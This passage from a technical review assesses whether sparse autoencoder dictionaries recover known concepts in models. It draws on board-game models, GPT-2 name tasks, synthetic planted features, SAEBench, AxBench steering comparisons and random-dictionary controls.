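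| | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The reconstruction scores support the objection to the Othello test. The best dictionaries encode most of the board state, but much of it is in latents for configurations of pieces, so a search for one latent per square would miss much of it.

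The Othello coverage score also understates the dictionaries' performance. Cao and colleagues reused the same evaluation code and noticed that it leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. They kept the uncorrected values to stay comparable with the 2024 results, which implies that the 0.52 in the table has the same maximum. Dividing it by 0.667 gives 0.78, which is much closer to the probes' score.

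The same correction also raises the score that an uninformative latent would get. One of the player's own discs sits on a given square in roughly a quarter of all positions, so a latent that was always on would have an F1 of about 0.4 for that property. Two thirds of 0.4 is 0.27, which matches the score for the model with random weights. On the corrected scale, the Othello dictionaries score 0.78, compared with about 0.40 for a latent that is always on. The chess properties are rarer, so such a latent would score lower on them. The appendix to the 2024 paper also gives lower figures for chess, with a coverage of 0.41 and a reconstruction score of 0.67.

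Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents. Five of the eight dictionaries came from the 2024 study. They chose versions with similar sparsity, averaging 184 to 260 active latents, so that differences would mostly reflect the design. Reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Across their wider sweep of settings, the highest uncorrected coverage was near 0.5, about the same as two years earlier. A poor score for one dictionary may therefore reflect that design more than sparse autoencoders in general.

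### Chess concepts

For chess, Karvonen and colleagues also used domain knowledge to list concepts that matter for play, such as forks and pins. They computed the same scores on a copy of the model with random weights, which changes the interpretation of some matches. The table gives the F1 of a linear probe on the trained model and the coverage of the best SAE on both the trained and random-weight models.

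| Concept | Linear probe | Best SAE, trained model | Best SAE, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Square is under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Square is a legal destination | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
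| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The dictionaries clearly found a latent for being in check and another for en passant. The similarly high score for having a queen, 0.96, is weaker evidence, because a dictionary for a network with random weights reaches 0.93. Queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on, so a latent that tracks the length of the game does nearly as well. The score for being able to give check, 0.54, is hardly better than the 0.52 for random weights, even though a probe shows that the trained model represents the concept well.

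The team had met the same problem with the pieces themselves. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the place in the move list alone predicts much of the board. An SAE on the first layer of the chess model, which holds very little board information, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when the test included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it didn't. The main results exclude these pieces. In language, there is no similar rule for identifying matches that the text alone can explain, which is another reason to also run every test on a randomised model.

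### Names in GPT-2 small

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a language model, GPT-2 small, instead of a board-game model. They studied indirect object identification, a task that the model can do and that earlier researchers had traced through the network. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary".

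The earlier work found that some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) detect which name occurs twice and where. Other heads, called name movers, then copy the name that occurs once. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John), and which of the two comes first.

They built their reference dictionary from the labels. The vector for an attribute value is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

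$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = \text{Mary}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big]$$

This is very nearly a difference of means. The reconstructed activation is the overall average plus three such vectors:

$$\hat a(p) = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

To make the model act as if the book were going to Mike, they subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Mike. Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently across the prompts. They recommend a regression when attributes are correlated.

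They checked this supervised dictionary before using it as a standard. More than 80% of the time, an edit made with the dictionary led the model to give the same next word as swapping in the activation from a prompt with the other name. This gives some assurance that the model uses these attributes.

Makelov and colleagues then compared SAEs with this dictionary. To test approximation, they replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how well the model still did the task. They also removed the reconstructed part and measured how badly the model failed. To test interpretability, they computed the F1 score between each latent and the attributes, including combinations of attributes and groups of names.

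The control test allows for dictionaries that carve up the task differently. Take a source activation $a_s$ and the activation $a_t$ from a prompt with the desired change. The method may remove some of the latents active in the first (a set $R$) and add some active in the second (a set $A$), up to $k$ in total, and picks those that bring the result closest to the target:

$$\min_{R,\,A,\;|R \cup A| \le k}\; \Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - a_t \Big\rVert_2$$

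where $d_i$ is a decoder vector and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its strengths in the two activations. The latents can differ from prompt to prompt, and nobody has to interpret them.

A dictionary could pass this test without representing each name separately. If it had one latent for every combination of names and order, swapping a single latent to edit one name would also overwrite the other names and their order. The team therefore also measured how much of the reconstructed activation each edit removed.

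### The first result on control

Task SAEs were trained on activations from the name prompts, and full-distribution SAEs on activations from ordinary web text. Both had many interpretable latents, and the interpretations agreed with earlier findings about each head. Judged on interpretability alone, both kinds would have seemed successful.

Control was much worse. The task SAEs could change the order attribute and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but they had to swap more latents than the supervised dictionary did. The web-text SAEs often needed to swap 32 or more latents for a measurable effect, and their edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues also trained task SAEs with decoder vectors frozen at random values. These did much worse than ordinary task SAEs but about as well as the web-text SAEs, so for this task the directions learned from web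 text were no more useful than random directions in a dictionary fitted to the right prompts.

The result for the repeated name is harder to interpret because the unedited model often gave the same answer as a correctly edited one, so the test can't show whether an edit worked.

### Feature occlusion

The task SAEs largely missed one kind of feature that the model uses, which lowers their recall. At one name-mover head, the activation that determines which earlier word the head attends to contains both names, and removing either lowers the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount. The SAEs consistently learned latents for individual indirect objects but hardly any for individual subjects, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion, where one concept hides another in the same activation.

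They suspected that length was the cause, because the supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. To test this, they subtracted part of the indirect-object vector from every activation and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subject names got latents of their own. A toy model with random vectors of the same lengths behaved similarly.

The standard loss gives a rough idea of why length matters. Suppose a feature of length $m$ stands alone. Without a latent for it, the rebuilding error is $m^2$. With a latent of strength $s$, the cost is $(m-s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is lowest at $s = m - \lambda/2$. The saving is then

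$$m^2 - \Big(\lambda m - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\Big) = \Big(m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, representing a feature of length 1 lowers the training loss by 0.25, while representing one 20% longer lowers it by 0.49, almost twice as much. Real activations contain many overlapping features, so this calculation can't explain the whole effect, but it shows how a small difference in length can lead to a large difference in what the dictionary learns. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

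The order attribute had the opposite problem. It has only two values, so two latents would be enough, but the SAEs split it among ten or more. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no apparent meaning in common. The team showed that this splitting can result from the training objective itself, not just from a failure of training. In a toy model with two clusters of points, a large dictionary of suitably random latents had a lower loss than the ideal dictionary with one latent per cluster, even with unlimited data.

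### Tuned dictionaries and public ones

Later work partly reversed the negative result on control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) searched more carefully for good SAEs, tried newer designs, and found that TopK SAEs could almost match the supervised features. In a revised version of the earlier paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) reported that TopK and gated SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary when edits were limited to removing one latent and adding another. A gated SAE decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The basic ReLU design was still much worse.

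The SAEs did improve, but the test conditions favored them. The successful SAEs were trained on prompts that varied only in the names and their order, which gave them an advantage like that of the template reviews used for sentiment. The TopK version kept exactly three latents active per activation, a number chosen to match the three attributes the researchers already knew about. The search also selected SAEs by how close their edits came to target activations, which can't be constructed without the labels. Dictionaries trained on web text still did worse.

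Results were also weaker when the researchers chose latents by their F1 with the attribute instead of letting the optimisation pick any active latents. Selection by F1 is the relevant case for someone who wants to change a name by finding "the Mary latent". The gated SAEs edited more accurately than the basic ones, even though their decoder vectors were somewhat less similar to the supervised ones. For the order attribute in particular, neither type of SAE had a single decoder vector close to the supervised one.

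Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, tested how well existing public dictionaries perform. Makelov's method needed prior knowledge of which heads matter and a separate SAE for each one. SAGE finds the relevant places automatically by estimating how much changing one attribute in each connection between heads would change the answer. It then uses SAEs trained on the activations of whole layers and selects the active decoder vectors that best align with a given head's output.

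On the name task in GPT-2 small, the supervised dictionary edited attributes with more than 90% success. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did much worse. For the subject and the order, swapping up to 16 latents hardly changed the model's predictions. The larger SAE did somewhat better on the indirect object, but still much worse than the supervised dictionary.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested an induction task, in which the model must continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, changing 16 latents of a public SAE gave the right prediction 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 0% without any changes. With two changes, the success rate was 25% for the SAE with about 65,000 latents and about 5% for the one with about 16,000. The supervised dictionaries succeeded in more than 80% of cases.

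Some of this gap may arise because SAGE applies whole-layer dictionaries to the outputs of single heads, which they were not trained on. But Makelov's web-text SAEs did not have this mismatch and still had trouble with the same task. Together, the results suggest that the training text explains most of the gap, as it did for the refusal direction in Qwen.

### Planted features

In both kinds of test so far, somebody had to decide what the features were. Korznikov and colleagues removed the uncertainty in that choice by generating the data themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The linear representation hypothesis therefore holds by construction, and the researchers know every entry in the correct dictionary.

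The SAEs were configured using knowledge of the right answer, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. This threshold is demanding because the chance level for a dictionary of this shape is about 0.4.

The tests compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which it stays off. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole dictionary, which pushes general features into the first part.

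In the first experiment, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three methods recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. Those three still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would take as a sign of a reasonably good dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to TopK's strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

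The second experiment gave the features very unequal frequencies, as real features seem to have. The most common feature fired in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000, with frequencies spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The Matryoshka design found somewhat more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

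A recall of 8% sounds like total failure, but each feature counts equally in it however rarely it appears. With frequencies spread this way, the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for a share of all firings of about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

If the recovered features are the most common ones, the dictionaries that recover 7% to 9% of the list account for 50% to 59% of the firings, and TopK, which recovers 43%, accounts for about 99%. These dictionaries would then describe much of what happens in a typical activation while missing more than half of the list. For a researcher looking for a rare behaviour, the share of the list recovered is the more relevant measure.

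By this formula, a feature has to fire in at least about 1 of every 35 samples to be among the top 8%, and about 1 of every 1,100 to be among the top 43%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and less tidy version, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to fire together, and most belong to trees, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does. This can cause feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent fires instead. They recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 latents, which can recover at most a quarter of the features, because dictionaries for real models are also smaller than the unknown number of features.

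Their main score for recovery therefore measures something else. It pairs decoder vectors with true features one to one, so as to make the total cosine as high as possible, and averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, $w_j$ a decoder vector and $d_i$ a true direction. With 4,096 latents, a score of 1 would mean that every latent is a true feature, even though three quarters of the features would have no latent. The score measures how reliable the latents are but gives little information about the features they miss.

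None of the designs tested scored perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Another design picks latents one at a time, by how well each fits the part of the activation not yet accounted for. It improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true ones. TopK, which did best in the smaller experiment, was not included in this comparison, so the two studies don't really conflict over which design is best. Both show that a design can reconstruct activations well and still recover the true features poorly.

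Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the metrics used to evaluate SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on this same benchmark and checks whether the usual proxy scores, such as the single-latent probe, rise and fall with the recovery of the true features, which can be checked only when those features are known.

### How far the results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that synthetic data is an easier test, since a design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument works only if the artificial problem is no harder than the real one in other respects, and the smaller experiment may well be harder. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 add noise to the reading of any one feature of roughly 0.44 times its typical strength ($\sqrt{19/100}$). In the larger benchmark,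 with 34 features active in 768 dimensions, the figure is about 0.21. It would also be about 0.21 in Gemma 2 2B if a token there has about a hundred active features, though nobody knows the real number. I would therefore put more weight on Korznikov's finding that rare features go missing first than on the 7% to 9% figure.

Frequency can't explain the Othello results, though. One of the player's own discs sits on a given square in about a quarter of positions, far more often than any feature appears in Korznikov's data, yet the dictionaries still tended not to give squares their own latents. The more likely reason is that board features are not sparse. About half of the 64 squares are occupied in a typical position, so a dictionary with one latent per disc would need more than thirty active latents to describe the board. Latents for common groups of discs can describe it with fewer. Experiments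 on OthelloGPT therefore test sparse autoencoders outside the conditions they were designed for, and the results apply best to concepts that are also present nearly all the time.

Truth may be such a concept, because almost every statement in a text is either true or false. If so, the Othello results are a reason to look for truth in groups of latents, each tied to some kind of statement, before concluding that a dictionary lacks it. Refusal is more like the planted rare features, at least in web text, which is consistent with the poor match from Qwen's web-text dictionary.

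The name task is the only one of these settings that involves a real language model and ordinary words, and it is also the narrowest. It covers three attributes, chosen because an earlier analysis had found them, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions of the same computation might fit equally well. The task can show that a dictionary lacks usable features for something the model demonstrably relies on, but it can't measure recall for GPT-2 small as a whole.

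The planted-feature results suggest a quick check for labelled directions in real models. Before looking for a refusal or sentiment latent in a dictionary, researchers could measure how often the labelled direction is strongly active on the dictionary's training text. If it is active on one token in a hundred thousand, the synthetic experiments would predict a missing latent. If it is active on one token in fifty, a missing latent needs another explanation, such as the feature being too weak to get its own latent or the dictionary having split it among several.

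## Large sets of labelled concepts and steering comparisons

Researchers have also tested dictionaries on long lists of concepts for which labelled text already existed or was easy to produce. These tests show how often a dictionary has a latent for a concept that people thought worth labelling, and let researchers compare that latent with a direction computed from the same labels.

### Sixty-one tasks

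The single-latent probe that Gao and colleagues ran on 61 two-way classification tasks reads a latent's score before the sparsity rule discards the weak ones. Apart from a constant, that score is $e_i \cdot x$, where $x$ is the activation and $e_i$ is the latent's row in the encoder matrix, so the prediction is

$$\Pr(\text{property} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w\,(e_i \cdot x) + b\big)$$

This is a linear probe that must use one of the dictionary's encoder rows as its direction. An unrestricted probe can use any direction, so it does at least as well as the best latent on the examples both are fitted to. The test measures how close any encoder row comes to the best direction labels could find. A latent can do well on the test without firing, because the sparsity rule may switch it off even when its score separates the examples well.

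The best latents scored much higher than the best single coordinates of the raw activation in GPT-2 small, and also scored higher in GPT-4. Larger dictionaries generally scored higher than smaller ones, and TopK dictionaries generally scored higher than ReLU ones. Scores rose and then fell as more latents were allowed to be active at once. Raw coordinates are a weak baseline because GPT-2 small has only 768 of them, so a search through many thousands of latents has more chances to find a good match.

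Gao and colleagues caution that their test assumes the labels correspond to natural features. This caveat matters even more for some labels in later collections. For example, a model may have no single concept for whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar test one of the eight measures in their *SAEBench* benchmark and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. For each concept, they pick the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a probe on only those latents. With one latent, this is a version of Gao's search that takes less compute. Every SAE clearly beat the raw coordinates, which scored 0.65 in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, but the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range regardless of design, size or sparsity. The highest single-latent scores came from large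 ReLU dictionaries with more than 200 latents active at a time, although other designs beat ReLU on five of the eight measures.

### 113 classification datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether classifiers trained on latents outperform classifiers trained on raw activations. Their 113 datasets cover questions such as whether a historical figure is male, whether a tweet is happy and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and read the activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they ranked latents by the same difference in average activation and trained a logistic classifier on the top 16 or the top 128. They compared these probes with methods trained on raw activations, which ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network.

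With so many SAEs to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on the test data by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked whichever method did best on validation data, and only then looked at its test score. They compared the test scores this procedure gave with and without SAE probes among the options.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having the option slightly lowered the average test score. This was unsurprising, since a probe with enough examples can find a good direction without help. The researchers expected latents to be more useful when data were poor, because a classifier that starts from a few meaningful latents has less to learn. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes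 gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the practitioner chose them for up to 40 datasets in some conditions.

They also tested eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language. SAE probes often generalized less well to these test texts than logistic regression did.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value across a text's tokens, and their baseline did the same with each raw coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues consider that baseline too weak because a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything. In their tests, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. Letting the SAE probes take the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell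 to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens with learned weights.

These results measure usefulness and are weaker evidence about whether the dictionary contains the concepts. Even a dictionary with a perfect latent for every label could at best tie with a good probe that has enough data. The scarce-data result is harder to reconcile with a dictionary that contains the concepts, because choosing among ready-made concepts should take fewer examples than finding a direction in thousands of dimensions.

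### What the best latents respond to

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the top 128 latents for each dataset one at a time and had GPT-4o describe the best. These are some of the single latents they examined:

| Label | AUROC of the latent | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions "living room" | 0.99 | The English phrase |
| Connected with Italy | 0.989 | Apparently Italian concepts, though GPT-4o described it as names of researchers |
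| Written by ChatGPT | 0.82 | Full stops and other punctuation |
| Headline from the Obama years | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often mathematical |
| Grammatical sentence | 0.76 | Ungrammatical text |

The "ChatGPT" latent reflects a flaw in the dataset. The machine-written texts tend to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, and the classifiers saw only the last token. When the team ran the logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it too was most active on punctuation. The labelled direction and the latent therefore agree, but neither represents authorship. A search for the best latent can exploit any flaw in the labels that a probe can, so agreement between the two doesn't rule out a flaw.

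The "living room" latent would count as a discovery at any reasonable threshold, but it is narrower than its label. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It was also less active on the phrase in each of the other languages tested.

The latent may have been better than its score on the grammar dataset. Many sentences labelled grammatical that it marked as ungrammatical looked ungrammatical to the researchers. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. All three did about equally well on the whole corrected set, so the latent must have done worse than the probes on the undisputed sentences. The probes had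 been trained on the faulty labels, so they had presumably learned some of the errors. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors, so finding them didn't require the dictionary.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in both the Gemma 2 2B and 9B chat models. Every concept was originally a machine-written description of an SAE latent on Neuronpedia, a public website. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that include it. The Gemma model's ordinary responses served as the 72 negative examples. The detection test added harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense.

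For steering, the researchers added each method's vector to the activations while the model answered everyday instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is 0 if any rating is 0. The averages over the four places are:

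| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction for detection and steering together.

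The latent with the matching description detected the concept poorly, with an AUROC of 0.695 on separate test examples. When the researchers instead scored every latent on the labelled training examples and chose the best one, the AUROC rose to 0.917. In most cases, the dictionary therefore seems to have contained a much better latent than the one chosen by its description. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions, which tend to name individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

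For recovering known concepts, the relevant figure is 0.917, not far below the labelled methods. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the test can hardly distinguish a latent for a concept from a latent for the vocabulary GPT-4o mini uses when asked to write about it. Different models wrote the positives and the ordinary negatives, so differences in writing style may also have helped every method. They would not have helped against the harder negatives, because GPT-4o mini wrote both those and the positives.

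Most steered answers scored 0 with either method. An answer scores 0 if it gets a 0 on any of the three scales, and otherwise scores at least 1. The latent's average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one in six of its answers scored above 0. For the difference of means, the limit is about one in four. The difference of means did modestly better than the latent, winning 58.7% of comparisons on individual concepts, with ties counted as half a win.

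Methods that detected concepts well also did not always steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents, a gap like the one Marks and Tegmark had found with truth probes. Choosing latents with labels greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A latent that fires when a concept is present may therefore have a decoder vector that does little to produce that concept.

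### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that AxBench had underrated SAEs by relying on poor descriptions. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that Stack Exchange users attach to their own posts, from eleven forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and sports. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent fired, and predicted a given tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They scored every pair of latent and tag by F1, adjusted for how common the tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little estimated effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

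Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents and rated the answers as in AxBench. Scores on several forums roughly matched LoRA's in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, mostly on instruction following and fluency, though the gap in how well answers included the concept had largely closed. Randomly chosen latents, labelled with their Neuronpedia descriptions, did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the new set-up wasn't simply more generous. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so better tuning probably explains little of the improvement.

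LoRA was not the strongest baseline, and its score is only loosely comparable because it was measured on AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, which suggests the tags are easier targets.

More importantly, AxBench fixed the concepts first and then looked for latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents and concepts together and kept only the best-matching pairs. This selection also used the tags as labels, so the method is supervised. Their results show that the dictionary contains a set of accurately named latents that can steer the model, but not how many of the forums' tags have such a latent, which is needed to measure recall.

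In support of the dictionaries, dropping the filter for effect on the output made only a modest difference. For the surviving pairs, a latent chosen for firing on posts about a subject usually also pushed the model towards that subject. Wu and colleagues had found no such benefit from choosing latents by detection, possibly because they had to find a latent for every concept on their list, including those with no good match.

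### Dictionaries with random parts

All these tests pick the best of many latents, so a high score could come from the size of the search. Korznikov and colleagues built three control dictionaries to measure this effect. One has decoder vectors frozen at random values, and another has a frozen random encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", lets the decoder vectors move during training but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Their main dictionaries have 73,728 latents and use activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

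In the main comparison, on the single-latent SAEBench test, the controls scored 0.69 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72, where guessing scores 0.50. At one sparsity setting, the version with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and the version with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. The controls also scored nearly as high as the fully trained SAEs on interpretability ratings (0.87 against 0.90).

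A rough calculation shows why a random encoder can do this well. Suppose that activations with and without a concept form two round clouds of the same spread, with centres $D$ standard deviations apart. Along a direction whose cosine with the line between the centres is $c$, the gap shrinks to $cD$, and the best threshold classifies a share $\Phi(cD/2)$ of examples correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 73,728 random directions in 500 effective dimensions, the best $c$ is about 0.21. The best random latent is then about 65% accurate on a concept that a full probe classifies with 97% accuracy, and about 74% accurate on one where the probe reaches 99.9%. If the activations used all 2,304 dimensions evenly, the best random latent would be only about 57% accurate on the first concept. Real activations aren't round clouds, but the calculation suggests that the floor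 depends on how easy the concept is, so no single accuracy threshold suits a whole list of concepts.

The single-latent test uses the encoder, which is still trained in both controls that restrict the decoder. The frozen decoder's score therefore shows that a dictionary can pass without learned decoder vectors, but not that a random dictionary can pass. The frozen encoder is the stricter control, and its score of 0.65 equals what Karvonen and colleagues got from raw coordinates at the same layer. That score is 0.15 above guessing, and training adds about 0.05 more.

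The soft-frozen version has a lot of room to learn. A decoder vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, because

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

has length one when $r$ and $t$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A cosine of 0.6 with a concept's direction is six times the chance level for a dictionary of this size.

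In the fact-editing test, researchers swap latent values between two cities to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The main scores are 0.73 for the controls and 0.72 for trained SAEs, and the soft-frozen version reached 0.78 at one setting. The frozen decoder reached only 0.57 to 0.62 over a range where trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the frozen encoder scored 0.63. A dictionary with strictly random parts is therefore clearly worse at editing than a trained one, though it still does surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, and say that an SAE design that substantially beat these controls would provide stronger evidence of real features.

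### How reliable the scores are

The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is also close to the noise in the test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran each SAEBench measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. On the single-latent test, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 for one run of each to reliably tell them apart. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds at one sparsity setting, so their gap may be real, but it is small. The version of the test that uses Kantamneni's 113 datasets had a threshold of only 0.004, making it the most reliable of the measures the paper tested.

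A low-noise test can still measure the wrong thing, so the audit also trained 35 dictionaries, each with room for about a quarter of the features, on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic features. It compared the dictionaries' probe scores with how well their decoder vectors matched the true directions. The single-latent score had a rank correlation with true recovery of 0.70 for tasks that depended on one feature within a dictionary's capacity and about 0.5 for tasks that combined two or three features. For single features beyond that capacity, the correlation was near zero, as it should be.

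The probe score is therefore informative about a dictionary, but it stops improving too early. Probes using 16 latents were more than 99% accurate on the single-feature tasks for nearly every trained dictionary, even though the dictionaries' average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score was also poor at separating similar dictionaries. In a comparison of four variants of one design on Gemma 2 2B, the best variant on the single-latent test was different for each of three training seeds. Two other SAEBench measures did worse. One tests whether removing a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted correlation, and on it an ideal dictionary made of the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

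### When a good best latent counts as a find

A high score for the best latent is weak evidence that the dictionary has found the concept unless the comparison includes a control. The useful figure is the latent's margin on that concept over the best latent of a dictionary with a random encoder. Averages across concepts hide this margin, since 0.72 against 0.65 could come from a small advantage on every concept or a large advantage on a few, and in the second case the dictionary would have found those few. The chess experiments compared each concept separately with a random-weights control, and the results supported the latent for being in check but not the one for still having a queen.

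The control only rules out matches that arise by chance. The latent for machine-written text would probably pass it, since a random encoder is unlikely to isolate punctuation equally well, even though the latent has nothing to do with authorship. Ruling out that kind of error takes new examples in which the shortcut no longer works, such as the translated "living room" texts. Steering is another test, because a punctuation latent would presumably not make a model write more like ChatGPT, though a latent can fail to steer for reasons unrelated to what it detects.

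Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) applied stricter checks of this kind outside language. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, they trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on a model of events in IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in Antarctic ice. The events are simulated, so the true direction of each neutrino is known. A main candidate latent had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.75 and stay above that level after the team matched positive and negative events on other properties, such as total light and number of pulses. The team then retested it on fresh events and repeated the search in dictionaries trained from other random starting points.

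A latent for bright events with little noise scored 0.911 on fresh events and 0.79 after matching. A counterpart of this latent passed every control in three of the four dictionaries, while a latent for noise-dominated events passed in only one. Removing the bright-event latent changed the error in the predicted direction by only 0.034 degrees, so passing the controls didn't mean that the model used the latent to work out a neutrino's direction. Replacing the whole activation with its average changed the prediction by about 56 degrees. A second output, trained on the same activations to predict the size of the error, did depend on the bright-event latent.

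Many latents that looked promising failed the checks, and some properties had no valid latent. A linear probe predicted the model's error in reconstructing direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed validation for it. Properties of an event's shape were often spread over many latents. A probe on all the latents predicted how concentrated the light was with an $R^2$ of 0.51, while the best single latent had an $R^2$ of 0.05, and it took 256 latents to reach 90% of the full probe's $R^2$. The depth of an event in the detector had no valid latent at the last layer, where the best candidate scored 0.598, but a dictionary trained on the second layer had one with an AUROC of 0.986.

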